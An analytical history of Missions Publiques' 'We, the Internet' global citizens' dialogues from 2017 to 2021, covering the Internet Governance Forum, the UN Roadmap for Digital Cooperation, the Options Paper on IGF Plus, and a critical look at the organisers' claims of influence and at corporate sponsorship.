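# We, the Internet at the UN Internet Governance Forum and in the follow-up to the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

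## 2017 to 2019: the case for asking citizens, and the first results at the forum

We, the Internet is a series of discussions in which ordinary people consider the future of the internet. Missions Publiques, a Paris organisation for citizen participation, has coordinated it since 2017. Participants spend about a day on questions such as disinformation or the control of personal data. They receive background material, talk in small groups and then answer a questionnaire. The organisers take the answers to people who make or influence internet policy, chiefly through the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly open meeting on the subject.

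### A forum without powers

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in 2003 and 2005. Governments there disagreed about who should oversee the internet, and they settled on a forum for discussion with no power to pass laws, set technical standards or order companies to change their products. The forum ran on a temporary mandate, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015, until member states made it permanent in December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) records the decision, and the civil society project CADE reported it in *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

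The 2019 meeting in Berlin drew 3,679 delegates from 161 countries to 200 sessions, by the Internet Governance Forum's own count. Delegates come from governments, companies, civil society (campaign groups and other non-profits), academia and the "technical community" of engineers and organisations that keep the network running. Multistakeholder governance means that these groups make policy together. The practical reason is that no single government runs the internet, private firms own much of it, and engineers have much of the knowledge. The boundaries between the groups are fairly loose. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* points out that the groups can be split or merged, and that the technical community overlaps with the others. People also change groups during their careers, and Tjahja, Meyer and Shahin (2021) used the forum's participant lists from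 2006 to 2019 to study that movement and what it means for the legitimacy of the multistakeholder model.

### The project and its backers

Yves Mathieu founded Missions Publiques in 1998. In 2015, before the Paris climate conference, the organisation led a debate among 10,000 people in 76 countries, according to *Global Citizens’ Dialogue*, a leaflet for the later We, the Internet project. Mathieu brought the same model to a session at the IGF in Geneva in December 2017. The Internet Governance Forum's *Towards a global initiative on the digital future* (2017) lists him and Divina Frau-Meigs of the association Savoir Devenir as the session's proposers, with co-organisers from the Council of Europe and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center.

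Mathieu explained the procedure at the launch, according to the transcript, *Towards a Global Citizens Debate on the Digital Future* (Internet Governance Forum, 2017). People meet face to face for at least a day, without experts in the room, and answer the same questions in every country. Those who cannot read get the background material as audio; about a third of the participants in the Mauritanian climate debate were illiterate. Mathieu ruled out a web platform because French users had spent less than five minutes giving an opinion on one, and because it would exclude people without an internet connection, whom he wanted to take part.

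Pilots followed in 2018. The organisers' plan, submitted to the Internet Governance Forum (2018), called for groups of 30 randomly selected people in 12 countries, some discussing set topics and others raising their own. Missions Publiques' *We, the Internet*, the organiser's project page, credits the pilots with helping to put the environment on the IGF's agenda in 2020, after participants brought it up. The only evidence for this link is the order of events. Others at the forum were already raising the subject, since one of its standing groups held a session on the internet, human rights and environmental issues in November 2018, according to the list in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Transcripts* (2018).

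Five larger workshops followed in October 2019, in Rwanda, Japan, Brazil, Germany and the camp for Rohingya refugees at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. The project page describes them as one on each continent, though two were in Asia and none in North America. The number of participants is uncertain. The organisers reported 300 in all, aged 17 to 82 and almost evenly split between women and men, while Digital Watch's *Global citizens’ debate on the future of internet* (2019) gave about 100 for each workshop. Local partners recruited the participants. In Germany the partner was the city of Mannheim, which had some experience of inviting residents at random.

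The project's money and direction came largely from the institutions it hoped to influence. The Paris Peace Forum's *Global Citizens' Debate on the Future of Internet* (2018) lists the official supporters that year as the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the Internet Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Google, Facebook, Mozilla, UNESCO and the German and Swiss governments later joined as partners. Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, describes an advisory board that sets the main direction, "identifies the key topics" and supports the process with money or in kind. Google, Facebook and the German Federal Foreign Office had seats on it. Germany also hosted the 2019 forum.

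Missions Publiques has a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to read its statements about influence with some care. In its self-description for EuroDIG's *NRI Assembly* (2019), a gathering at the European regional forum on internet governance, it said it builds coalitions of partners, holds the debates and then pushes the results into policy-making.

### Why ask citizens at all

The argument begins with the principle that, in fairness, people affected by a system should have a say in its design. In *The Pragmatic School of Thought in Open Science*, McCarthy, Mahony and colleagues take this principle from participatory design, a movement that began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1960s and 1970s. Two of the five authors worked for Missions Publiques. The internet affects nearly everyone, including people who are not online. But the principle does not specify what kind of say people should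 have, and a vote in a national election might satisfy it.

The organisers also make a claim about what citizens know. Mathieu argued in Geneva that stakeholders in a negotiation all "have an agenda", while citizens chosen for their diversity have none and bring expertise on their own lives and the places where they live. Saying that citizens have no agenda is too strong, because they have interests as parents, workers and customers, but they have no employer or membership whose position they must defend. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols and by then at Google, supported the point about expertise, saying that a multinational company gains from hearing what the public expects on trust, safety and privacy.

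A poll could deliver some of that, but the case for a whole day of discussion is that people's answers change once they have heard the arguments. Jeanne Perreul of Missions Publiques said at a round table summarised by Renaissance Numérique (2024) that the organisation wants "an informed view" from participants rather than an opinion.

The next argument concerns legitimacy. Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, the project's American partner, describes the existing process as one "driven largely by organized interests". On its page about the dialogues, *We the Internet*, the consortium argues that a diverse set of lay people would add accountability and trust. This is plausible, since people may accept a rule more readily if others like them, with no position to protect, have examined it. But that would depend on people hearing about the dialogues, which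 they could easily miss when only a few hundred take part.

The last step in the argument is that consulting citizens might help to break deadlocks. Tazi, a member of the Missions Publiques team, wants citizens involved especially in controversial matters such as encryption and the responsibility of platforms (*Internet governance with and for citizens*). On encryption, police forces want access to encrypted messages, security engineers answer that any opening will also serve criminals, and neither side can give much ground. Citizens who had listened to both might show officials which settlement the public would tolerate, and make it easier for them to defend adopting it. In 2019 this was still a hope. The workshops had asked where people stood between anonymity and transparency online, but the organisers had not yet analysed the answers when they came to Berlin. The encryption specialist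 on their panel there valued the dialogues as a way to raise awareness of the dangers of weakening encryption, which is closer to persuading the public than to consulting it.

### Who already speaks for users

Sébastien Bachollet belonged to the At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for individual users within ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses. At the launch, he objected that ICANN or the Internet Society might already be doing some of what Missions Publiques proposed. He also doubted that anyone could be a "global citizen", since no such citizenship exists. Frau-Meigs replied that "end user" was the worse term, because it had led the field to treat people as mere consumers.

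A participant from New Zealand gave a better answer in the same session. She said her organisation was really the only one in the country that represented internet users, and that without debate among actual citizens it represented only its members, "who are not a very diverse bunch of people". Cost also limits who can attend. The civil society network APC (2018) complained that the forum had met two years running in an expensive Western European city, which kept some people from the global South away. The next forum, in Berlin, was the third in a row in such a city. Companies know a good deal about their customers from market research, but that research covers people's habits and what they expect of a service, not who they think should govern the internet.

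Parliaments are a stronger alternative to asking citizens directly. In Berlin, a speaker for the German hosts conceded that elected representatives already reflect what citizens think, but argued that such a complex and fast-changing field still needs direct feedback. Max Senges, who worked at Google and also sat on the project's academic advisory board, welcomed the 120 parliamentarians at the meeting and preferred representation through parliaments. That argument carries weight in a working democracy, but very little for the refugees of Cox's Bazar, who have no parliament to turn to.

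### Knowledge, influence and money

The organisers expected doubts about citizens' competence. Their 2018 proposal acknowledged that giving people in remote areas, some of them offline, a share in decision-making might look like "an odd idea". To counter these doubts, they pointed to how participants' answers changed between morning and afternoon. In 2019 participants ended the day more inclined to see the internet as an opportunity, and the organisers reported large shifts on disinformation and digital identity. In 2018 the national partner in Uganda had similarly seen many of the morning's misconceptions disappear by evening.

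Senges, speaking in a personal capacity in Berlin, called these shifts the main strength of the exercise, since they suggest that asking people without preparation gives the wrong results. He also praised the briefing papers, which reviewers had checked and which set out several options with the case for and against each. But the more a day of reading and discussion changes people's minds, the more the results depend on who chose the reading. Cerf said the reasons behind the shift had to reach the rest of the population, not just the people in the room. Antoine Vergne, who leads the project at Missions Publiques, answered that national partners could spread them, and that ideally there would be dialogues in thousands of places every year. Without something on that scale, the informed view of a few hundred people may differ from what the public thinks, and a politician who follows it could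 lack public support.

The IGF has no powers of its own, so it is unclear what influence it could give citizens. Senges said he would "strongly disagree" with any model that gave citizens a vote alongside the other groups, and he thought it "a misunderstanding that the governance actually happens here". Participants exchange ideas at the IGF, and afterwards governments make laws and companies make products.

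A youth representative from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, took the opposite view in the same session. Youth organisations there draw up policy jointly with governments, which forces everyone to avoid jargon, and the speaker wanted ordinary citizens to be much more involved in the structure of the IGF. The Council's youth department makes policy, however, so young people can share in that work. At the IGF, citizens could at most help shape the discussion. That role is worth more if the forum produces something, and participants in EuroDIG's *Future of the IGF 2018* (2018) were already asking for concrete results or some form of consensus, even if the forum made no decisions.

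The role of the companies is the most awkward point. APC has written that corporate dominance has eroded the public character of the internet, and it names Google and Facebook among the firms whose business models conflict with the public interest. This distrust extends to multistakeholder bodies. According to the Just Net Coalition's *Mehr als 170 Zivilgesellschaftliche Gruppen widersetzen sich Plänen*, more than 170 civil society groups opposed plans for a stronger global body on digital governance because they expected the largest technology firms to dominate it. Defenders of the multistakeholder model usually answer that it needs more participants. Jordan Carter argued along these lines in Digital Watch's *Legitimacy of multistakeholderism in IG spaces* (2023), and We, the Internet fits this argument well.

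But adding citizens does not remove the companies from the board that picks the topics. Governments, UNESCO and the Wikimedia Foundation also sat on it, so it is unlikely that one firm could dictate the agenda. This mix of members does less to prevent the board from leaving out a question that none of them wanted to ask.

### Berlin, November 2019

The forum met in Berlin from 25 to 29 November, and Missions Publiques appeared twice. On the first day it let experts try the method. Morgane Fleury divided the audience into four groups and took them through the questions on disinformation that the citizens had been asked, starting with how exposed they felt and how confident they were of spotting a false report. According to the forum's session description, one purpose was to see how far the concerns of experts and citizens differed.

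For the citizens' side of that comparison, Digital Watch reported that 53% of participants in the five workshops called the spread of misinformation a problem for themselves, and 86% called it a problem for the world. The gap is unsurprising, because people often believe that others are easier to fool than themselves. Digital Watch also cautioned that participants in the refugee camp were unwilling to put much in writing, and that the same protocol gives different results under different political conditions.

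The main presentation was an open forum on the afternoon of 28 November. It drew roughly 40 people on site, according to the official report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2019). Vergne presented the results, and the transcript of *Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2019) records the reactions.

On disinformation, the citizens ranked education first by a wide margin, fact-checking tools second, and regulation, whether by governments or by the companies themselves, last. That order could suit companies that dislike regulation, which is why their seats on the board matter, although this is not evidence that they influenced the result. The panel was less sure about education. Cerf pointed out that well-educated Americans also spread falsehoods, and that repeating a false claim to deny it can make people remember it. A UNESCO official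 agreed that education was central but did not want to leave the whole responsibility with users. A delegate from Afghanistan wanted laws, while an American worried that the label "disinformation" could silence dissent. Vergne replied that the citizens had argued at length over the related question of where satire ends and disinformation begins.

The audience voted on the same questions by phone. When Vergne read out the results on how serious a problem disinformation was, three people had answered, all choosing "very problematic". He joked about the sample, which was too small to test whether experts and citizens think alike.

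The citizens gave more detailed answers about digital identity, which is how people prove who they are online. The workshops compared three models: a single identity for everything, a separate one for each service, and several identities, perhaps one each for health, finance and communication. About 40% chose several identities, as a compromise between convenience and limiting the damage from a successful hack. Cerf had come to the same view. The citizens preferred that all stakeholders decide together by consensus how to govern such systems. If that failed, they leaned towards governments and companies.

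Vergne then asked Cerf whether IGF Plus, a plan for a stronger forum, could accommodate this wish for joint decisions. Cerf had sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which had proposed the plan that June. He talked about the practical problems of authentication, including the 300 or so accounts he had to manage and the need for common standards, and suggested that IGF Plus bring use cases to the people who build authentication products. He did not say what part citizens might have in IGF Plus.

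Two participants from the Mannheim workshop delivered messages to decision-makers. Elena asked that all schools teach children about the hardware, software and processes of the internet, and said she had been shocked by how many of the terms used at the conference she still did not know. Frank wanted the forum to treat the protection of personal data as a priority, with worldwide rules on who may use, change and delete it. The low ranking of regulation concerned only disinformation, but on personal data, which Vergne called a big discussion in all the workshops, Frank wanted binding rules that the sponsoring companies would have to obey.

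According to the programme, delegates would work at small tables to turn the results into actions for their own organisations. Instead, a panel reacted and the audience commented. The official report recorded broad agreement that citizens' voices were essential to the forum's discussions, but its section on policy recommendations listed no commitment by any government, company or UN body. The only entry was Vergne's announcement that the full-scale process would hold citizens' dialogues in more than 100 countries in June 2020. In Geneva, Mathieu had imagined holding the dialogues in September 2019, and the 2018 proposal had mentioned 160 countries.

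## June to September 2020: the stakeholder dialogue and the UN Roadmap

IGF Plus, the plan Vergne had asked Cerf about in Berlin, came from the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in July 2018. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma co-chaired the Panel, whose 20 members served in a personal capacity. Its June 2019 report dealt mostly with access, skills, human rights and security. The part that concerned the IGF was Recommendation 5A/B, on how governments, companies and others should work together on digital questions. The Panel asked Guterres to run an open consultation on new arrangements, starting from three models in the report.

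### Three models

The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation did not favour any one model. According to its *Mechanisms for Global Digital Cooperation*, members were not unanimous about how the models should look or work. The Panel's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation* gives the details.

IGF Plus would keep the existing forum and add to it. An advisory group would choose a few policy issues for each year, and a "cooperation accelerator" would connect institutions already working on the same issue in different places. An observatory and help desk would pass requests for advice to the right organisation. The most ambitious part, the "policy incubator", would respond to reports of a missing rule by checking whether existing rules could fill the gap. If they could not, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other bodies with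 the power to decide. The incubator would make no binding decisions.

Distributed co-governance is modelled on the way engineers set internet standards. In bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, people with an interest in a problem form a group, work out a solution and publish it for others to adopt. The Panel wanted to extend this to wider economic and social questions. Networks would form around single issues and design voluntary norms, and permanent platforms would host the networks. A loose "network of networks" would hold an annual forum to keep the results consistent. Governments could turn norms they liked into law.

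The digital commons architecture draws on agreements between states to treat parts of the sea and outer space as a common inheritance. A UN agency, an industry consortium or another organisation would lead a track on one problem, such as the use of AI in health, and an annual meeting would turn the lessons from all the tracks into guidance.

All three models were supposed to include special measures for developing countries, women and marginalised groups. None of them gives a role to ordinary citizens chosen at random. The accelerator comes closest, since it would convene coalitions for groups such as young people and the elderly.

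### The follow-up and the Roadmap

The UN then contacted its member states and more than 300 organisations, and over 100 sent feedback. Eight round tables of specialists, each led by "champions", considered the recommendations. The champions for Recommendation 5A/B were Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to Guterres. Around 30 "key constituents" joined them, including ICANN, the Internet Society and APC.

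Guterres gave his own response in the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (United Nations, 2020). The official text (A/74/821) is dated 29 May 2020, and the Roadmap was launched on 11 June. Guterres observed that momentum seemed to favour IGF Plus, although some participants wanted to keep examining the other two models. Member states were also considering a trial of distributed co-governance at national or regional level.

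Guterres then listed seven ideas for improving the forum and promised to implement them "as appropriate". The most consequential was a "strategic and empowered" high-level body, which would deal with urgent issues and carry the forum's recommendations to institutions that could act on them. He also wanted an agenda with fewer topics, a track for ministers or parliamentarians, and stronger links with the national, regional and youth forums that meet under the IGF name. The remaining ideas concerned fundraising, publicity and work between annual meetings. He did not settle on a model, because the consultations were due to continue for some months.

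### Four online sessions

Missions Publiques had planned to contribute to this consultation. Its session proposal to the Internet Governance Forum included a stakeholder dialogue on Recommendation 5A/B alongside the citizens' dialogues, with recommendations to be submitted to the UN. Both were to take place face to face on 6 June 2020, but because of the pandemic, the organisers moved the stakeholder dialogue online and postponed the citizens' dialogues until October.

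The stakeholder dialogue had four three-hour sessions on 5 and 6 June. Anyone could register, and the organisers sent background material in advance. The Internet Society's Switzerland Chapter, whose board members took part, described the procedure (ISOC Switzerland Chapter, 2020). After a 15-minute overview of the three models, participants discussed the pros and cons in small groups and filled in a questionnaire on their preferred model. The organisers shared the results, and the groups then discussed the potential and limits of the chosen model and what it could borrow from the others. A second questionnaire and a plenary session followed. The groups worked in English, French or Spanish, each with a facilitator and a note-taker.

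Missions Publiques' *Crossed interview* gives an attendance of more than 200 people from over 80 countries, though a figure of 300 also circulates. McCarthy and colleagues received 97 survey replies, so on either count fewer than half of the participants answered. Their breakdown by sex and age (39.2% women, 55.7% men, and nearly a third aged 26 to 35) probably describes only those who replied, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 97.

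The participants were interested in internet governance and had chosen to come. Missions Publiques interviewed three of them afterwards: Olga Cavalli, who co-founded a school on internet governance in Argentina, a digital strategist from Trinidad and Tobago, and the president of the IGF in Côte d'Ivoire. Cavalli said she had met many old friends. No expertise was required, but open registration for an online discussion of three institutional models is unlikely to attract many outsiders. Mathieu had earlier objected that web platforms shut out people who are offline. This matters less in a meeting of specialists, but it is a good reason not to present the June results as the views of citizens.

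### What the participants wanted

McCarthy and colleagues, two of whose five members worked for Missions Publiques, grouped the results under five findings.

The first is that reform should begin with better inclusion. Participants wanted more companies, governments (especially legislators) and citizens in the forum, so that it would be more than a "civil society chamber" with little power to carry anything out. They asked for money to bring people from the global South to meetings, better ways to join remotely, and an independent check on who was represented.

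Transparency and guidance came next. Participants found the system hard to enter and repeatedly said "keep it simple", but suggested little about how to simplify it. They wanted the help desk to guide newcomers and the various bodies to have clear rules for choosing their members.

Participants said leadership should be trustworthy and stable. They generally trusted the UN and the IGF, but they warned against decisions made behind the scenes and wanted secretariat posts to rotate, partly to answer charges of "digital colonisation".

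On coordination, the stakeholders were wary of adding platforms to a crowded field. They wanted sessions on specific issues instead of broad areas, and they wanted technical and policy specialists to work more closely together. They also wanted private companies involved, but under some form of regulation.

The last finding was that sixty per cent thought the IGF's trust fund, which uses donations to pay for the forum's secretariat, was useful but needed to grow. They wanted larger contributions from big companies and a fair share for national and regional forums. They recognised that corporate money could bring undue influence, and left that problem for further research.

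The findings are themes that the facilitators and researchers drew from the discussion notes. The people who coded and grouped the material had a good deal of control over the results, although McCarthy and colleagues call the analysis "stakeholder-led". McCarthy and colleagues also leave out the result of the vote on the three models, although the sessions were designed to produce one.

The academic paper quotes participants from Argentina, Trinidad and Tobago and Côte d'Ivoire in almost exactly the words of the three interviews that Missions Publiques had published on its website. In his interview, Salyou Fanny of Côte d'Ivoire asked for "less leadership and more cooperation between key players". In the paper he asks only for "more cooperation", while the rest of the sentence is the same. A single remark does not overturn the finding on leadership, but agreement on it may have been less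 complete than the paper suggests.

### The Options Paper

Missions Publiques sent the recommendations to the German Foreign Ministry, which was drafting the Options Paper with its partners. The ministry also sat on the advisory board of We, the Internet, and McCarthy and colleagues write that it approved and distributed the results of the dialogue. These ties made the recommendations almost certain to reach the drafters, so their arrival is little evidence of whether a government unconnected to the project would have taken any notice.

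The July draft, *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, 2020), sorts proposals into those with "wide support" and "alternative" ones for further discussion. IGF Plus had by far the most support as a starting point. Nobody wanted the forum to negotiate treaties, but participants disagreed about what it should produce instead. The draft lists policy recommendations as a widely supported option and keeping the forum purely for discussion as an alternative.

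The champions presented the finished paper to Guterres on 3 September. *EuroDIG update on Recommendation 5A/B* (Carvell, 2020) summarised it for the European regional forum. The paper mainly proposed a stronger IGF with a small leadership group, a cooperation accelerator, closer ties to the Secretary-General's office and professional fundraising. The IGF would build on its existing working groups, which met between the annual meetings, instead of creating a new policy incubator. It would still make no binding decisions.

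The response within the IGF was favourable but divided on leadership. In its *Response to the paper on “Options for the Future of Digital Cooperation”* (2020), a working group of the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, the committee that plans the annual meeting, welcomed the central role for the forum. Some of the working group's members thought that prominent people in a new high-level body could speak directly to decision-makers. Others feared that it would eclipse the forum and compete with the Advisory Group. The working group offered three possible designs but could not agree on any of them.

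### Did the results enter the Roadmap?

In 2023, Missions Publiques was looking for partners for a new round of dialogues. *The Global Citizens’ Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse*, which it published that year, states that the Secretary-General's office "incorporated the Dialogue's results into its Roadmap on Digital Cooperation". It gives this as an example of the lasting impact of "engaging citizens worldwide".

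The statement cannot be literally true, because the Roadmap is dated 29 May, a week before the stakeholder dialogue and more than four months before the citizens' dialogue of 10 October. The Roadmap was launched on 11 June, five days after the stakeholder dialogue ended, but the wording of its seven proposals for the forum did not change between the text of 29 May and the designed edition of June 2020.

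The content of the Roadmap does not support the claim either. The document, including its annex and notes, does not mention Missions Publiques, We, the Internet or citizens' dialogues. The annex lists the members of all eight round tables, and Missions Publiques is not among them. The Roadmap does not name the hundred or so organisations that sent earlier feedback. Missions Publiques could have been one of them, but its feedback could not have included the results of a dialogue that had not yet taken place.

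More charitably, "Roadmap" may have been shorthand for the whole UN process that followed the Panel's report. McCarthy and colleagues had written that the results would feed into "the process of the Roadmap", and Guterres had left the question of models open for further consultation. The German Federal Foreign Office's article on the Options Paper, *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020), also links the Secretary-General's initiative to the Roadmap without clearly distinguishing the Roadmap from the Options Paper. Observers did distinguish the two documents. Digital Watch (2020), for example, expected the Roadmap "together with the options paper" to inform a later decision by Guterres.

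Even on this reading, the results would be those of the stakeholders in June. McCarthy and colleagues were more careful than the later note, saying only that the results were "well aligned" with the Roadmap. This is accurate, since both call for a more focused agenda, stronger national forums and better funding. But people in the field had been discussing these ideas since the Panel's report, and the Roadmap contained them before the dialogue began.

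### Shared wording, uncertain origin

The dialogue is much more likely to have influenced the Options Paper. The annex to the July draft by the Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates lists the consultations behind the paper and names Missions Publiques as the convener of a worldwide online discussion among stakeholders from over 80 countries. This is direct evidence from the governments in charge that the June dialogue was part of the official process. Other contributions included round tables, regional meetings and more than 30 written submissions.

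The annex is evidence only of the draft, so it does not establish whether the final paper kept the reference to Missions Publiques. The champions changed some of the text before September. For instance, the draft proposed "soft law or norm-building instruments", while the forum's working group quotes the final version as proposing "non-binding policy recommendations". The draft also left more UN funding open for discussion, but Carvell reports that the final paper ruled out direct UN funding for lack of support.

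Several proposals in the July draft closely resemble the findings of the dialogue. The organisers presented their own side-by-side comparison at the IGF that November. The table below uses the draft's categories.

| Proposal reported by McCarthy and colleagues | Category in the July draft |
|---|---|
| An external, independent check on whether all stakeholder groups are represented | Wide support |
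| Technical and policy specialists discuss a problem separately, then develop a joint solution | Alternative |
| A channel from national forums to the policy incubator | Alternative |
| A fair and transparent division of funds between global activities and local or national ones | Alternative |
| Clear rules on how the various bodies select their members | Alternative |

Only the independent check was in the stronger category. The channel to the policy incubator had poor prospects because the widely supported option was to develop existing groups rather than create an incubator. The request to bring in citizens, which was closest to the purpose of We, the Internet, fared worse, as the draft's section on inclusivity names governments, companies, professional experts and marginalised groups, but not citizens.

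The wording is so similar that either one text drew on the other or both drew on a third. Both call for clear rules "so that there is an understanding about how to participate meaningfully". Both also refer to the "potency and responsibility" of private funders, an odd English phrase that two groups of writers are very unlikely to have chosen independently.

The dates allow for borrowing in either direction. The drafters had the dialogue's recommendations from June and could have copied from them. McCarthy and colleagues published in 2021, well after the July draft, and mention that the Options Paper had already incorporated the results of the official round tables. They may have used the paper's language when they wrote up their findings.

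Some of the ideas were also widely shared by then. The policy incubator came from the Panel. National and regional forums had been running their own survey on IGF Plus since March, according to EuroDIG's *NEWS on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation*. On 5 June, the day the stakeholder dialogue opened, they sent the champions the results in the NRIs Task Force's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives* (2020). These forums had an obvious interest in a stronger connection to the global forum and a larger share of the money, and could have arrived at both ideas without Missions Publiques.

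The dialogue's own report could settle the question. Missions Publiques promised it for the summer of 2020, and McCarthy and colleagues write that it appeared on the project's website. If a version from before 20 July contained the same unusual phrases, that would be strong evidence that the drafters took them from the dialogue. If the phrases were missing, McCarthy and colleagues more likely took them from the draft.

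## October 2020 to 2021: the citizens' results before the forum

Missions Publiques held the citizens' dialogue it had postponed in June in October 2020. The organisers had hoped for more than 10,000 people in over 100 countries, but about 5,500 people in 70 countries took part, according to Participedia. Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020) gives 77 countries, and Vergne later used a figure of 80, which seems to include countries that joined only the stakeholder dialogue. All the countries were meant to meet on 10 October, but Fiji met a week early, the Americans met two weeks late, and a few countries had yet to hold their dialogues when Missions Publiques presented the results on 4 November.

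### Who took part

National partners recruited the participants. Each submitted a strategy for reaching a mix of ages, sexes, education levels, occupations, regions and degrees of internet access, and Missions Publiques reviewed it. Most partners combined their own networks, social media and randomly distributed letters. Some sent recruiters into the street, and others persuaded telecommunication companies to connect people who had no internet.

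*The Global Citizens' Dialogue on the Future of the Internet (Fiji)* (Prasad, Nisha and colleagues, 2021) describes how 25 recruiters each invited at least three people from different backgrounds and encouraged others to enrol. The University of Fiji received 350 completed forms and chose 120 people for their diversity, of whom 100 came. In the United States, Missions Publiques left the organising to Arizona State University. People applied online, and those who attended both four-hour sessions received a $75 gift card. These methods do not select people at random, but they can reach people whom a letter would miss.

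Participedia reports that 39% of participants were under 25 and 26.5% were between 25 and 34, and that educated people were also overrepresented. Vergne defended the large share of under-25s by comparing it with the world's population, but that population includes small children, who did not attend. Asia and the Pacific have more than half of the world's people but supplied only 19.4% of participants, fewer than Latin America and the Caribbean (25.1%) or Africa (23.4%).

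About half of the dialogues took place online, including Brazil's, where some participants travelled for hours, a few by boat, to reach a church or public centre with a connection. The sessions covered people's own use of the internet, personal data, disinformation, artificial intelligence and internet governance. Each began with a short video setting out contrasting views and ended with questions, some of which the whole table answered together. Partners in 24 countries added a session of their own, such as Fiji's on staying safe online.

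### One hour at the online forum

The 2020 IGF met by video, and Missions Publiques had an hour on 4 November. The Internet Governance Forum lists the German and Swiss governments and the European Commission as co-organisers of the session. All eight speakers whom Vergne introduced had ties to the project. Four came from its backers, Google, Facebook and the two governments, three came from its national partners in Italy, Brazil and Ukraine, and Lynn St Amour chaired its advisory board. Missions Publiques had announced that it would ask decision-makers what they intended to do about the results, but Vergne mostly asked for their reactions. The programme had also set aside 35 minutes for small groups, but a panel took up the time, as in Berlin.

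Vergne warned that the results were preliminary and that the dialogue was "not an opinion poll", because people had answered after receiving information and discussing it. Half of the participants thought society's growing collection and use of data was equally an opportunity and a threat, and 25% thought it was more an opportunity. Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future*, the organisers' account of the session, calls this a "positive position", a generous description given that half saw as much threat as opportunity. 58% wanted to make all decisions about their own data, including whether to sell it, and over 15% wanted the collection to stop altogether.

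Each table of participants considered six kinds of remedy for disinformation, including new laws and human or technical checks on content. The tables rated how urgent and how effective each remedy would be if carried out by public bodies, companies and civil society. Education came first for all three, as it had in the 2019 workshops. Raquel Gatto, who had helped run the Brazilian dialogue, noted that participants were less sure that education by companies would be effective.

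Most participants preferred global decisions on AI (72%), internet governance (66%) and access to the internet (64%). They saw disinformation and data more as regional, national or local matters. Most (87%) also wanted citizens' dialogues to become a normal part of making decisions about the future of the internet.

The audience could answer some of the same questions by phone. It largely agreed with the citizens on data. The citizens' most popular answer on free expression, with 43%, was that the same rules against harm should apply in public and private spaces, while the audience preferred rules that depend on context. Vergne pointed out the difference before the panel moved on.

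### The figures in the final results

The final results, which Vergne showed a year later, mostly matched these findings. Education still ranked first, and AI still headed the list of subjects for global decisions. About 70% of tables gave priority to education for public bodies, compared with 69% in the preliminary count. Vergne stated the finding on data more strongly at one of the 2021 sessions, saying that "a huge majority" saw both opportunity and threat, whereas the preliminary figure had been half.

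Some of the percentages are shares of groups, not of individual participants. In the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of that 2021 session, Vergne explained that the results on education came from groups of six to eight people who had to agree on an answer. The groups also rated the levels of decision-making. A group where five out of eight people favour education counts the same as one where all eight do, so 70% of groups could correspond to a rather different share of individuals.

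The result on AI has a further weakness, because citizens believed they knew too little about AI to comment on it, and the subject drew fewer contributions than the others, according to Participedia's summary of the final report. Their preference for global decisions may therefore reflect a sense that AI is large and crosses borders more than any view about which body should regulate it. The answers on ethics are also mixed. An overwhelming majority thought that organisations should hire specialists in AI ethics, but ethics came last when participants ranked priorities for AI policy, behind others such as responsibility and privacy, according to Tazi's summary of the recommendations. The ranking made participants choose between priorities, which the question about hiring did not.

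### What the speakers offered

Vint Cerf had at first thought Vergne's idea of asking the world about the internet was mad. He had reacted much the same way to the Google founders' plan to download and index the whole web. He now praised the dialogue and said that informing the public was as valuable as collecting its answers. He agreed that users should know what data companies collect and why, but doubted that they wanted to approve every transfer. He suggested letting people set their preferences once, in a framework that companies would then follow. He did not say that Google would build such a framework or change anything else because of the results.

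Simon Kreye of the German foreign office went further. His ministry had joined the project to learn what citizens thought about disinformation, and he had not expected education to come first because it had seemed to him "too soft of an answer". He said that Germany would use the results, together with the EU and Missions Publiques, to inform the European debate and would "try to make sure" that they were taken into account. He named the European Democracy Action Plan, which he expected on 2 December, and the Digital Services Act, whose first draft he expected around the end of the year. Germany held the presidency of the Council of the EU, so the promise had some value, but the action plan was due in four weeks, which left citizens little time to change it.

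Participants rated other people as more exposed to disinformation than themselves: 36% felt exposed, while 57.9% thought that people in their own country were, and 51.9% thought so of people elsewhere. Kreye also read this as confirmation that disinformation crosses borders, but the question was about who is exposed, so the answers do not show where the falsehoods come from.

Livia Walpen of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications made the most specific proposal. She supported making citizens' dialogues a permanent feature of the IGF. She said a worldwide dialogue every year would be too much, but the forum might start with a representative selection of citizens from different countries in every region, who would meet annually and give their views on that year's main themes. She thought this fitted the spirit of IGF Plus and said Switzerland stood "ready to further support" such work.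 She did not name a budget, a starting date or a body to make the decision. Switzerland could not have introduced the scheme alone, because the forum belongs to the UN.

Erlingur Erlingsson of Facebook congratulated the organisers and said that the company supported the dialogues "so far". He spoke mostly about multistakeholder governance, which he contrasted with the Chinese model of a closed and monitored internet and with similar moves by Russia and Turkey. He welcomed the finding that companies should take part in decisions without leading them or making them alone. This was something of a concession from a company of Facebook's size, but it also suited Facebook, which preferred collaborative regulation to rules made by governments alone.

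Cerf and Erlingsson offered praise and their companies' general views, while Kreye and Walpen promised support. None of the four committed an institution to a specific action by a set date. Concettina Cassa, who had moderated the Italian discussion of data, made a smaller offer that was easier to keep. She suggested sharing the results with an IGF working group on new technologies, which she coordinated and which was due to meet the following week.

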